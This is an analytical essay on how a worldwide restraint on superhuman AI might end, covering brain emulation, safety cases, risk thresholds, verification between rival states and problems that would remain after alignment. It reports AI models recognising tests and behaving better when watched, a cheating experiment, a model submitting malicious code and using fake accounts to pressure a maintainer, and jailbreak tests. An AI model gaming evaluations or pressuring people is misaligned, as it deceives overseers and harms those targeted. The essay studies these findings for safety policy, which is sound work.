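The time needed is a more immediate problem. Carlsmith expects it to take more than a decade to do the research, create the enhanced people and have them do their work. If Anyone Builds It likewise gives enhanced people years or decades to work on alignment, and rejects the idea that they could win a race against AI companies. If scientists enhanced embryos rather than adults, the children would also have to grow up. If the whole plan took 30 years, a ban with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 74 per cent chance of lasting that long. With a 5 per cent chance each year, that falls to about 21 per cent.

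Enhancement might help even if alignment stayed unsolved. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, suggests that cleverer people would design better treaties and institutions. They might also speed up medicine and other sciences so much that superhuman AI had less to add. Both effects would make it easier to keep avoiding superhuman AI, perhaps for a very long time.

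*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), on human intelligence amplification, gives a short argument for this optimism. Making people less intelligent would not lower the risk of extinction, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. The argument leaves out what the cleverer people would work on. Some of them might discover how to train superhuman AI on a few chips, which would make a ban fail. Whether they made the world safer would depend on how well governments could still restrict that research.

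### Emulated brains that improve themselves

Carlsmith mentions in a footnote a version of the enhancement plan in which nobody returns to ordinary AI. Enhanced humans would concentrate on whole brain emulation, reproducing the workings of a particular human brain in a computer. The emulated people would then research how to increase their own intelligence. If they succeeded, the first superhuman minds would be descended from human ones, and nobody would have had to align a system trained from scratch.

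*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a suggestion that emulation is probably the safest path to human-level AI, especially if scientists emulate people with unusually good morals. It also gives the objection that an emulation might be less moral than the original person because its surroundings and abilities would be so different.

Scientists are a long way from trying it. The most complete simulations, of a tiny worm, reproduce basic movement but cannot learn. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) projects full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish in three to eight years and of a human brain in a few decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes an older estimate of roughly a 50 per cent chance of human emulation by 2064. Fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so a large new effort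 could bring the date forward.

A sceptical LessWrong essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates what emulating a human brain would involve. Technicians would have to preserve the brain, cut it into about 1.2 million blocks and image the blocks finely enough to trace each of its roughly 170 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. They would need about 16,000 microscopes to finish in a year. Running the emulation at the speed of a living person would take between 10,000 and 40,000 H100 chips and cost about $40,000 an hour, enough to hire about 200 senior professionals.

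The essay's main objection is that AI systems would be cheaper and better than emulations by the time emulations exist. This matters much less under a worldwide ban, because nobody could use the better AI. The author agrees that a moratorium offers the best case for emulation. But the same ban would slow emulation down. The author thinks emulation could take about a year once people have human-level AI to help, and the estimates of several decades are more relevant to a world that stops before then.

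Accuracy may be a harder problem than cost. An emulation that thinks for more than a few minutes has to learn and form memories, so scientists need to know how each kind of synapse changes over hours and days. They do not know this yet, and they cannot observe these changes in a living brain at the necessary resolution. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all alter how people think or feel, so a copy with slightly wrong rules for learning might wake up with a different personality or, in the words of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, "effectively drunk or insane". Nobody could scan the brain again, because the first scan would have destroyed it.

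The *State of Brain Emulation Report* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough technical review, does not settle whether scientists could avoid this. It defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's internal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, and it leaves out questions of personality preservation. Those questions are central to an exit from restraint, because the reason to emulate a trustworthy person is to get a trustworthy copy.

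Making an emulated person far more intelligent would change their brain more than any drug does, and somebody would have to check that their values had survived. Carlsmith himself describes the emulations as increasing their intelligence "while remaining suitably aligned". If they needed 20 rounds of improvement, and each round had a 2 per cent chance of corrupting their values undetected, they would have about a one-in-three chance of ending up with values nobody had intended.

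An emulation would start with human values, so researchers would only have to preserve them, whereas with ordinary AI they have to instil them first. But keeping a mind's goals stable while its abilities grow is a large part of the alignment problem, and it may be harder in an evolved brain than in an engineered system. The research would differ from today's alignment research but have much the same aim.

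A ban might also forbid an emulation project. An emulated person who had become better than humans at nearly all cognitive work would be a superhuman AI for the purposes of a treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the coalition extend its research restrictions to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The project would also need far more chips than the draft allows outside monitored facilities. Governments would have to exempt the project, and they would presumably want to know first why it was safe.

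### What if the danger is smaller than people feared?

Restraint could end well without a breakthrough in alignment, because researchers might discover that superhuman AI was never as dangerous as they had thought. Carlsmith distinguishes how hard the problem is, which nobody can choose, from how well people respond to it. Whether common training methods produce systems that scheme against their developers is part of how hard the problem is. If they don't, researchers could find that out without inventing a better method. Safety research can expand the range of systems people can build safely, but better measurement may show that the range was already wider than they thought.

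Something like this happened with recombinant DNA. Biologists replaced their 1974 moratorium with strict safety rules, and the United States relaxed those rules over the following years as experiments suggested that the work was less dangerous than the biologists had feared. They had an advantage that AI researchers lack, because they could study weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, where a mistake was unlikely to cause human extinction.

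The effect on the estimated risk could be large. Suppose people think it equally likely that superhuman AI is hard to control, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, or easy to control, with a 2 per cent chance. The overall risk is then 41 per cent. Now suppose research produces a result that is 20 times as likely if control is easy as if it is hard. The chance that control is hard falls to about 5 per cent, and the overall risk to about 6 per cent. A government that refused to accept a 41 per cent risk might reasonably be prepared to discuss a 6 per cent risk, even though the research has not made any system safer.

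Few results would be that informative. The most obvious evidence is good behaviour, but a system might behave well because it is safe or because it detects the test. If safe systems always passed the tests and dangerous ones passed nine times in ten, a pass would lower the overall risk only from 41 to 39 per cent. Decades of good behaviour might add very little if every dangerous system passed for the same reason.

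For stronger evidence, researchers need results that a dangerous system would be unlikely to produce. They could train some models to have hidden goals and see whether independent teams found them. They could also study how goals form during training, test whether findings from small models hold for larger ones, and try to read a model's goals from its internal workings. Finke suggests a possible condition of this kind, a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain with a complete set of features that people understand. Alignment researchers already work on all of these. So even learning that alignment was easy would probably take a good deal of alignment research, though it might not take a new alignment method.

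Researchers could find some reassuring evidence without knowing an AI system's goals. They might find that superhuman intelligence gives less power than people expect, for instance because factories, laboratories and armies would still take a long time to build. They might also find that the world has become so well defended that a misaligned system could do only limited damage.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence could ever be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, are cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a time, for example if AI can break into power grids before anyone has used AI to secure them. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapons that nobody has prepared for. These arguments don't prove that defence would fail. But anyone relying on it would have to show that it worked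 against an opponent more capable than any that people have faced, which would be at least as difficult as inspecting the system's goals.

Somebody would also have to decide whether the evidence was good enough. Finke considers having a council of experts estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. If the two figures were close, the agreement would no longer be reducing that risk much. The governments might still disagree with the council, perhaps because they were more cautious or cared more about unemployment than about rogue AI. Finke would begin by asking AI experts in the United States and China what they think the risks are and how to reduce them. Their answers would probably conflict at present, but Finke expects opinions to converge as the risks become clearer.

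Researchers may come to agree that the danger is greater than most people thought. Research into the size of a risk can support a longer ban as easily as a shorter one, so nobody can plan on a reassuring answer. AI companies would also have a lot of money at stake in the answer, so outsiders would need to check any claim that belief in the danger was mistaken, just as they would check a claim to have solved alignment.

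### Settling for less

Another possibility is that governments keep the ban and people lose interest in lifting it. In *Engineering the future*, Chapter 9 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that tools short of superhuman AI could provide almost everything humanity wants from it, though he admits that curing diseases would take longer.

This approach avoids superhuman AI without making it safer. Finke cites Aguirre as someone who would never develop certain levels of AI, but in the chapter Aguirre supports a conditional prohibition, though the condition is very demanding. Aguirre proposes not to replace humanity with machines "at least for a while", and writes that if superintelligence turns out to offer something unique, people can wait until they can build it "in a guaranteed safe and beneficial way".

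Tools would also need some assurance of safety. Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw, which is easier to live with than a pet tiger but not harmless. For systems that act on their own, he wants a guarantee, meaning a number for the chance of failure and a reason to believe it. Mathematicians and software engineers can already prove that short programs have certain simple properties, and Aguirre hopes they can prove properties such as that a person can always switch a program off. Proving such things about a tool with limited abilities should be much easier than proving that a superintelligence has good goals, so this path would still need safety research, but the research should be easier.

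Finke also raises the possibility of writing the restriction so that it never needs relaxing. A limit on computation measures danger only indirectly, so governments have to revise it as they learn more. They could instead ban AI systems that can do particular things, such as copy themselves onto other computers without help or do a large share of the world's intellectual work. Everything else would remain legal. But inspectors would need tests that developers could not cheat, and nobody has them yet. Governments would also have to agree on which abilities were too valuable to ban.

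Settling for narrower AI works only if everyone does it. If a thousand laboratories build only tools and one does not, the danger returns as soon as that laboratory can build something more than a tool. Carlsmith therefore regards tool AI as a safer place to stop temporarily while working out what to do next. The tools might shorten the wait. For example, a narrow system good at neuroscience could speed up brain emulation, and one good at proofs could help check safety claims.

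### How much of the premise survives

Restraint can end without depending on alignment. It can end on a set date or in a panic, and the world might still avoid disaster. If superhuman AI happens to be safe by default, people who built it without checking would be as well off as people who had checked. But they would have been lucky, and no government could offer its rivals the hope of good luck as grounds for lifting a ban.

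There may also be safe ways out that don't require anyone to solve alignment. Good evidence might show that there was less of an alignment problem to solve. External safeguards might contain a misaligned system well enough for people to use it, and Carlsmith counts this as safety progress alongside work on a system's motives. Scher and colleagues think containment is unlikely to work even for early human-level systems, but they have not shown that it is impossible. An emulated brain might keep its human values as it became more capable.

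All three would still need technical work on the mind itself or on ways to contain it, and somebody outside the project would have to be able to check the result. The premise therefore holds in a qualified form. If restraint is to end with people deliberately building superhuman AI at a risk they have good reason to accept, they must first have verified evidence that the particular kind of system is safe enough. They are unlikely to get that evidence without substantial research into alignment or something very close to it.

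## How safe must a system be shown to be before work resumes?

A government deciding whether to lift a ban needs to know whether the next system is safe enough to build. That is a narrower question than whether alignment has been solved, which campaigners and AI companies often treat as the condition for resuming work. The government might be able to answer it before anyone has solved alignment in general. It might also face researchers who believe they have solved alignment but cannot convince anyone outside their own company.

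### What "solved" and "verified" mean

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, uses "alignment" in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) to mean that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people set for it. That definition applies to one model at a time. A developer could align one system and fail with its successor, so calling alignment "solved" is ambiguous. It can mean that researchers have aligned a particular superhuman system well enough to use its main abilities safely, which is roughly how Carlsmith uses the word, or that they have a method that will work on every later system. Carlsmith would not plan on having such a method, which is one reason he favours approval at each new level of capability.

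A developer can also align a system without being able to show it. Verifying safety requires an agreed limit on risk, good evidence that the system falls below it, and an outsider to examine that evidence. Any of these can be missing. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The model may have been safe, but AISI did not get to check it before release.

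A system can also be verified as safe without being aligned, for instance if inspectors confirm that a misaligned system is securely contained. A government therefore needs verified safety before it lifts a ban, and alignment matters because it is probably the most promising way to achieve that safety.

### Proof, consensus or a safety case

The strictest standard would be a formal proof. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a way to obtain one, which Finke summarises. Researchers would train a neural network, then extract the algorithm it had learned using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. They would express their safety requirements as proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof a computer can check. Such a proof might rule out harmful outputs or limit their probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024),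 by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a wider family of methods that combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on it, and a verifier that proves the AI system will keep to the specification.

Rival governments might like this standard, because each could run the proof checker itself. But a proof's guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the world it assumes. Suppose a proof limits the chance of catastrophe to one in a million, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the world model leaves out something important. The real risk could then be close to 5 per cent, and a more careful proof using the same model would not reduce it.

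Finke suggests that governments could relax an agreement once developers had such proofs for a class of systems offering a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. Governments could also publish a list of open problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and ask an expert council to judge the answers.

But many AI developers now treat provable safety as intractable, so Finke also considers conditions taken from current practice. In 2025 Zou and colleagues gave testers good incentives and a fixed amount of time to make an AI system produce harmful content. Many testers succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all of them. The testers spent about 3,000 hours in total, far less than the public spends with a released model. When the researchers opened the challenge to everyone, several people beat all ten cases within five days. A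 government that had lifted a restriction after the private test would have regretted it within a week. The test also covered only misuse by people, so a system that resisted every tester could still have harmful goals of its own.

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for expert consensus, but the experts would still need evidence to judge, such as proofs, test results or a good theory. Even if they agreed about the risk, they could disagree about whether to take it. Two scientists who both put the danger at 5 per cent might vote differently, one for resuming work because a parent is dying and the other against it because she has small children.

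The size of the required majority matters a lot. Suppose a system is safe, but each of 100 experts independently has a 2 per cent chance of dissenting anyway. All 100 would agree only 13 per cent of the time, whereas at least 90 would agree almost every time. Requiring unanimity would therefore usually keep the ban in place even though the system was safe.

Carlsmith objects to demands for formal proof or near-total consensus because waiting is also risky. Suppose research has already cut the danger from AI to 1 per cent, and a proof that removes the rest would take another century. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting for the proof would mean accepting a risk of nearly 10 per cent to avoid one of 1 per cent.

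Carlsmith prefers a safety case for each new level of capability, at least as detailed as those regulators now require for nuclear power or commercial flight. It would be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the system meets clear standards. AI companies currently have to do far less than this.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of what a safety case for an AI system might look like, although Anthropic wrote it about its own models. Anthropic makes its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of adversarially designed training processes, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat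 unlikely".

Several moderate reasons to think a system is safe can add up to a strong case, but only if they would not all fail together. If each of four independent checks missed a misaligned model one time in three, all four would miss it only one time in 81. If they shared a blind spot, they could all miss it one time in three. An outside reviewer of a safety case should therefore spend a lot of time looking for shared blind spots.

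Approving one level at a time means reviewers judge a system only slightly more capable than the ones they know, but it also lets small risks accumulate. If a regulator approved 20 levels, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. The regulator would need to limit the total risk and allot most of it to the later levels, since early systems would be too weak to do irreparable harm. The method also depends on each system resembling the last. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

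### How low is low enough?

A regulator who accepts safety cases still has to choose what level of risk to allow. Bostrom's timing model provides one, under strong assumptions. The model is for deciding when to launch rather than whether to, but like his go/no-go model, it counts only people now alive.

Let *P* be the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and *s* the proportion by which research reduces that chance each year. As before, *m*₀ is the yearly chance of death before a launch and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful one. If people wait one more year:

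- The chance that the launch kills everyone falls by *sP*.
- They live one more ordinary year. This is worth *m*₁ of the life that success would bring, or one year in 1,400.
- They have a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch. They lose the long life only if the launch would have worked, so this costs them *m*₀(1 − *P*).

Waiting pays for as long as the two gains exceed the loss. Life expectancy peaks when they are equal:

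*sP* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *P*)

Solving for *P* gives the risk at which to launch:

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*)

Bostrom gets the same result with calculus. He writes the life expectancy from a launch at time *t* as

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)) / *m*₁

where the first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch and the second is the time they can expect afterwards. He then finds the *t* at which this total stops rising.

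The table applies the rule to a danger that starts at 50 per cent. The last column shows what happens if safety research is ten times slower. The first two rows use Bostrom's 1,400 years. The third row counts only the survival of civilisation, on the assumption that a successful launch would remove every other threat to it.

| Whose risk counts | Yearly risk while waiting | If research cuts the danger by 10% a year | If research cuts it by 1% a year |
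|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | Launch at 19%, after 9 to 10 years | Launch at once, at 50% |
| People now alive, Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | Launch at 6%, after about 21 years | Launch at 39%, after about 25 years |
| Civilisation as a whole | 0.1% | Launch at 1%, after about 39 years | Launch at 9%, after about 170 years |

These are illustrations, since nobody has measured the starting risk or the speed of safety research. But they show how much the answer depends on whose interests count. At the faster rate of research, the acceptable risk varies from 1 to 19 per cent across the three rows, even though the AI system and the rate of progress are the same in each.

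Each choice looks bad by the standards of the others. On Bostrom's figures, a launch after nine and a half years gives the average person about 900 years of life, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting 39 years would reduce the average to about 545, because most people now alive would die first. Somebody concerned only with the survival of civilisation would still prefer the later launch, because it gives civilisation about a 95 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with about 80 per cent for the launch after nine and a half years. A 19 per cent risk to eight billion people means about 1.5 billion deaths on average, which no aviation or nuclear regulator would consider.

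Bostrom and Carlsmith disagree about the annual death rate even when they count the same people. Bostrom divides one by the 40 years the average person has left. Carlsmith divides about 60 million deaths a year by a population of about eight billion. He thinks Bostrom's figure is too high, though he has not fully worked out why the two figures differ.

Age explains much of the difference. The world's population is young, so fewer than one person in a hundred dies each year, but the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow old. A constant rate of 0.75 per cent would give them another 133 years on average, which is too long, while a constant 2.5 per cent overstates how many will die in the next decade. The rule depends on the death rate at the time of the decision. If that rate had risen to 1 per cent, the best time to launch would be after about 18 years, when the danger had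 fallen to about 8 per cent. Carlsmith's figure is therefore probably the better guide, even for people now alive.

People also differ widely from the average. On the same assumptions, someone with 10 years left to live would want to launch almost immediately, while someone with 60 years left would wait about 13 years, until the danger had fallen to 14 per cent.

Using his own figures, Carlsmith reaches the looser conclusion that further delay is worthwhile as long as each year cuts the danger from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

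The rule is a poor standard for regulators to adopt directly, because a company could loosen its own limit by neglecting safety research. The rule allows more risk when research is slow, since waiting then achieves less. This makes sense for a patient who has no prospect of a better surgeon, but a regulator would have to base *s* on what a serious research effort could achieve rather than on what the company had done.

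### Following the evidence instead of the calendar

The rule also assumes that people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom drops this assumption in a more complicated model, where they have to find out by testing.

In Bostrom's model, the first capable system has an unknown initial chance of causing a catastrophe, equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Safety work then reduces the risk. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, developers run a new test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The people in charge update their beliefs after every test, and about every 18 days they decide whether to launch or keep waiting. Bostrom works backwards from the end to find the best decision for each date and state of belief.

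A few test results can change beliefs a lot. Before any test, the average risk is 50 per cent. Leaving aside improvements from safety work, a single pass lowers it to about 20 per cent, three passes in a row lower it to about 9 per cent, and a single failure raises it to about 80 per cent. The tests separate terrible systems from ones that are not obviously terrible, but they are much worse at distinguishing a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

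Bostrom compared this policy with the best fixed-length pause chosen without any tests. The policy that responded to tests did better because it allowed an early launch when the system kept passing and a longer wait when it kept failing. The improvement was small in percentage terms, partly because he assumed that the tests were infrequent and not very sensitive.

This is a good argument against ending a pause on a set date, but it works only if the people in charge act on the results. The International Whaling Commission had a scientific method for deciding when hunting could resume but never used it. A company with a scheduled launch might also ignore a failed safety test.

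### Systems that suspect a test

Bostrom's tests are informative because a dangerous system cannot recognise them and behave well just to pass, but real systems are increasingly able to do this. They also seem to be getting harder to monitor in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems monitorable.

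A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, and Anthropic looked for cases in which the suspicion mattered. An investigator used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored how strongly each model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the connection was clear in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

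A small experiment by another LessWrong writer suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark that measured agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

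OpenAI researchers studied six models on long tasks in which the models came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better because they were being tested. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the explanation was right and worsened them if it was wrong.

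These findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a test and revealed that it measured behaviour, so the model could guess what the examiners wanted. The main problem may therefore be that models guess what examiners want, which can make them look safer than they are if they guess correctly, or more dangerous if they guess wrong.

If systems can recognise tests, test results could still give a government good reason to keep a ban, but very little reason to lift one. In Bostrom's example of seven equally likely systems, suppose that the system recognises and passes nine out of ten of the tests it would otherwise have failed. Three passes in a row then lower the average risk only from 50 to about 45 per cent, instead of to 9. A single failure still raises it from 50 to about 80 per cent.

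AISI learned in July 2026 that a failure can be serious even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. This caused no real-world harm. AISI's researchers reran the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whether or not the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

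That seems right, with one qualification from Hsu and Arnesen's results. A model may fail a test because it has misunderstood the test's purpose, so a regulator should investigate a failure before deciding what it means.

Good results are harder to interpret. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and both found that newer models behaved better. But they disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If two expert bodies cannot agree on why newer models behave better, governments will struggle to agree that a superhuman model passed its tests because it is safe and not because it recognized them.

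OpenAI can discover that its tests are misleading by comparing how its models behave in tests with how they behave in actual use. A regulator deciding whether to allow the first superhuman system would have no data from actual use, and could not safely gather any, since the first failure might be impossible to correct.

Developers have other methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, as Anthropic did, and this method does not require the model to be unaware of the test. A safety case for a superhuman system would need at least some strong evidence of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

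### Approving a rival's system

Even a developer with a convincing safety case has to show it to someone who can approve it. Within one country, that can be a regulator that builds no AI and keeps each company's secrets from its competitors. Carlsmith has not found an equally good arrangement for rival states.

Suppose that the United States and China have agreed to stop, and the United States wants permission to build a slightly more capable system. It takes its safety case to an international body, which needs to know how the developer would train the system. Some of the body's staff are Chinese, and others might secretly work for China. American officials would assume that the training methods would soon reach Beijing. If China had a hidden project, running on chips that inspectors had missed, it could use the methods immediately. The American request might therefore help China build an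 unsafe system, and the restraint would probably collapse sooner. China would have the same worry about its own secrets.

The inspectors could ask for less and only question the finished model, as an ordinary user does, which would teach them little about how to build one. But models' ability to tell when they are being tested undermines this kind of evidence most. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found this ability not only in American models but also in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. More reliable evidence, such as training records or access to a model's internal workings, would reveal much more to a rival.

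Carlsmith considers several ways around this. Governments could share their methods openly, but the leading country would then give up its lead, which Finke puts at about seven months for the United States over China. Its security officials would probably refuse, though they would lose less by agreeing if spies were going to steal the methods anyway. The two countries could instead approve no systems at all, but then the restraint would have no way to end. Or one coalition could impose the limits on its rivals and approve only its own systems, which would protect its secrets but concentrate a frightening amount of power.

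Sharing safety research is a smaller problem. It can also reveal secrets, but countries would not have to share all of their research with one another if a trusted body checked each country's safety cases.

Carlsmith also hopes that more neutral inspectors or AI-assisted verification might help. For example, the two governments could jointly build an AI inspector, let it read the safety case inside a sealed facility, and allow only its verdict to leave. Neither country's officials would see the other's methods. But both governments would first have to be convinced that the inspector was honest and that nobody had tampered with it. An inspector much less capable than the system it examined would be easier to trust, but it might miss something that system was hiding.

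## Is solved alignment enough to lift the restraint?

Suppose inspectors whom both the United States and China trust have confirmed that a superhuman AI system reliably does what its developers intend. Governments would then know that people could control the system, but not who those people would be or what they would do with it, and an aligned system would work as reliably for a dictator as for a hospital.

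In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Alignment mainly addresses the danger from autonomous agents. It could make misuse worse, because it gives malicious users a more dependable tool.

### What alignment leaves unsolved

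A 2026 essay, *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, lists dangers that would remain even if alignment were solved. Criminals or terrorists could misuse an aligned system. A small group could use one to seize power, suddenly or gradually. People could slowly lose their influence as AI took over their work and decisions, and many could permanently lose their jobs. AI systems might be able to suffer, and their makers might ignore that suffering or the suffering of animals. Conflicts could cause enormous suffering. Humanity could also build its future on mistaken moral beliefs.

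The essay argues that any one of these problems could ruin the future, so solving the others would not be enough. If there were eight such problems, and people had an independent 90 per cent chance of solving each in time, their chance of solving all eight would be only 43 per cent. A pause gives them more time to work on all the problems at once.

The problems are connected, since good institutions might deal with misuse, coups and unemployment together. They also differ in how easily people could recover from a mistake. A democracy that handled unemployment badly could change its policy after ten years, but it probably could not remove a ruler who commanded a superintelligence. The author's minimum is therefore shorter than the full list. Before anyone builds superintelligence, people need to solve misuse and the concentration of power, and find a way to keep its values open to change without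 making those two dangers worse.

These problems would keep developing during a pause. Most proposals would let people keep using existing models, which could go on replacing workers or helping governments watch their opponents. One reader of the essay, who also favours slowing down, would time the pause for when AI can speed up work on the remaining problems. This reader would also take more care than most campaigners to prevent the pause itself from concentrating power.

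### Locked in or obedient

An obvious answer is to build the aligned system first and ask it to solve everything else. The essay's author thinks this fails, for the following reasons:

1. An aligned superintelligence either has locked-in values, which nobody can change, or is corrigible, meaning that it obeys the people in charge and lets them change its goals.
2. If its values are locked in, nobody can correct a moral mistake afterwards, so people have to answer the moral questions before they build it.
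3. If it is corrigible, people can take as long as they like over the moral questions, with its help.
4. But the first people to command a corrigible system could use it to take over the world. If everyone could command one, some would do enormous harm.
5. So people have to solve either the moral problems or the political ones in advance.

As an example of the second step, a superintelligence given fixed values by a well-meaning government in 1800 might still be enforcing laws that deny women the vote.

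In *Aligned to whom?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares make a proposal that would make the moral questions less pressing: align a future superintelligence to the "coherent extrapolated volition" of all living humans. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, and would look for points on which they converged. Its makers would lock in a procedure instead of a list of moral answers, but they would still have to get the procedure right the first time, including whom to count. Animals, for instance, would matter only as far as living humans cared about them, or would care on reflection. The post-alignment essay says this may be the best option for locked-in values, but that no AI developer is working on it.

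Yudkowsky and Soares advise world leaders to leave the question of whose values to use until later. Countries don't have to agree about morality to agree that they don't want to die, and discussing what to do with a superintelligence makes it look like a prize worth racing for. This advice is sensible for starting a ban but risky for ending one, because superintelligence really would be a prize once researchers had solved alignment. In Carlsmith's example, two rival countries both wait because rushing would probably kill them. Solving alignment would remove that reason to wait, and whichever country moved first might dominate the other permanently. A ban could therefore be weakest just after the breakthrough that was supposed to end it safely. Governments are more likely to agree to share control while none of them knows who would win.

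### Could the system solve the rest?

One commenter on *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* replied that an aligned superintelligence would solve every problem it lists. The commenter argued that corrigible systems would not stay corrigible for long. A system that has to check with its owner would lose a conflict with one that does not, so owners would drop that requirement. One system would then defeat the others, or they would agree to act as one. If the resulting system wanted what its makers would want on reflection, it would treat animals, workers and other AI systems as its makers would wish.

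Solving alignment would solve the problems only from the makers' point of view. The commenter accepts this and concludes that what matters is who is in the room when somebody switches the system on. The essay's author replied that there is "basically zero chance" of good people winning that struggle, because power-hungry people would win it. That is probably too strong, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer its rivals. But few people would want to depend on the winner's self-restraint.

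The commenter's argument also assumes a race. If a worldwide restraint held and a single supervised project built the first superintelligence, the system would have no rival to outmanoeuvre, and its operators would have less reason to release it from their control. If the restraint were lifted carefully, a corrigible system could be more stable than the commenter expects.

Another commenter doubted that a superintelligence would be good at philosophy just because it was good at other things. Researchers can check a proof or test a drug, but they have no agreed way to check a moral conclusion, which makes moral reasoning hard to train. A system that is brilliant at medicine could still be wrong about justice, and argue for its view very persuasively.

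### Could it answer to many parties?

Another reply is that there are options besides locked-in values and obedience. The system could refuse to help anyone seize power, but let people change its values through a legitimate process that requires approval from several parties. Some constitutions work a little like this. Germany's parliament can amend most of the constitution with a two-thirds majority in both chambers, but it may not abolish democracy.

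The essay objects that even this system has one value locked in, and that nobody knows how to specify "don't let people do power grabs" while leaving everything else open to change. It draws on Max Harms's argument that pure corrigibility is a safer target than any set of values. Developers who slightly miss that target can probably still correct the system, but they may be stuck with the result if they slightly misdescribe a permanent value.

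The objection shows that the middle way is difficult, not impossible. Some of the protection could sit outside the system. For example, five governments could each hold part of a cryptographic key, so that none could alter the system alone. The system would still have to recognise whether their approval was genuine, since a government might sign under threat or because the system had talked it into signing. The governments would also have to agree on who holds the keys, and the countries left out might regard the arrangement as a cartel. This is the most promising of the replies, but it would take further research and a difficult treaty. The commenter who proposed it still thinks people should pause or at least slow down.

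### Is the rest just politics?

In a later comment, the commenter who expected superintelligence to solve everything said that the remaining task could still be very hard. The commenter compared it to a high-stakes version of getting the right person elected president, which is a struggle for power rather than a theoretical puzzle.

That description fits misuse and coups, but it doesn't fit moral error or the welfare of AI systems well. Nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer, and we can't find out by holding an election. Also, if the wrong people controlled a superintelligence, voters might never be able to remove them the way they can remove a president after four years.

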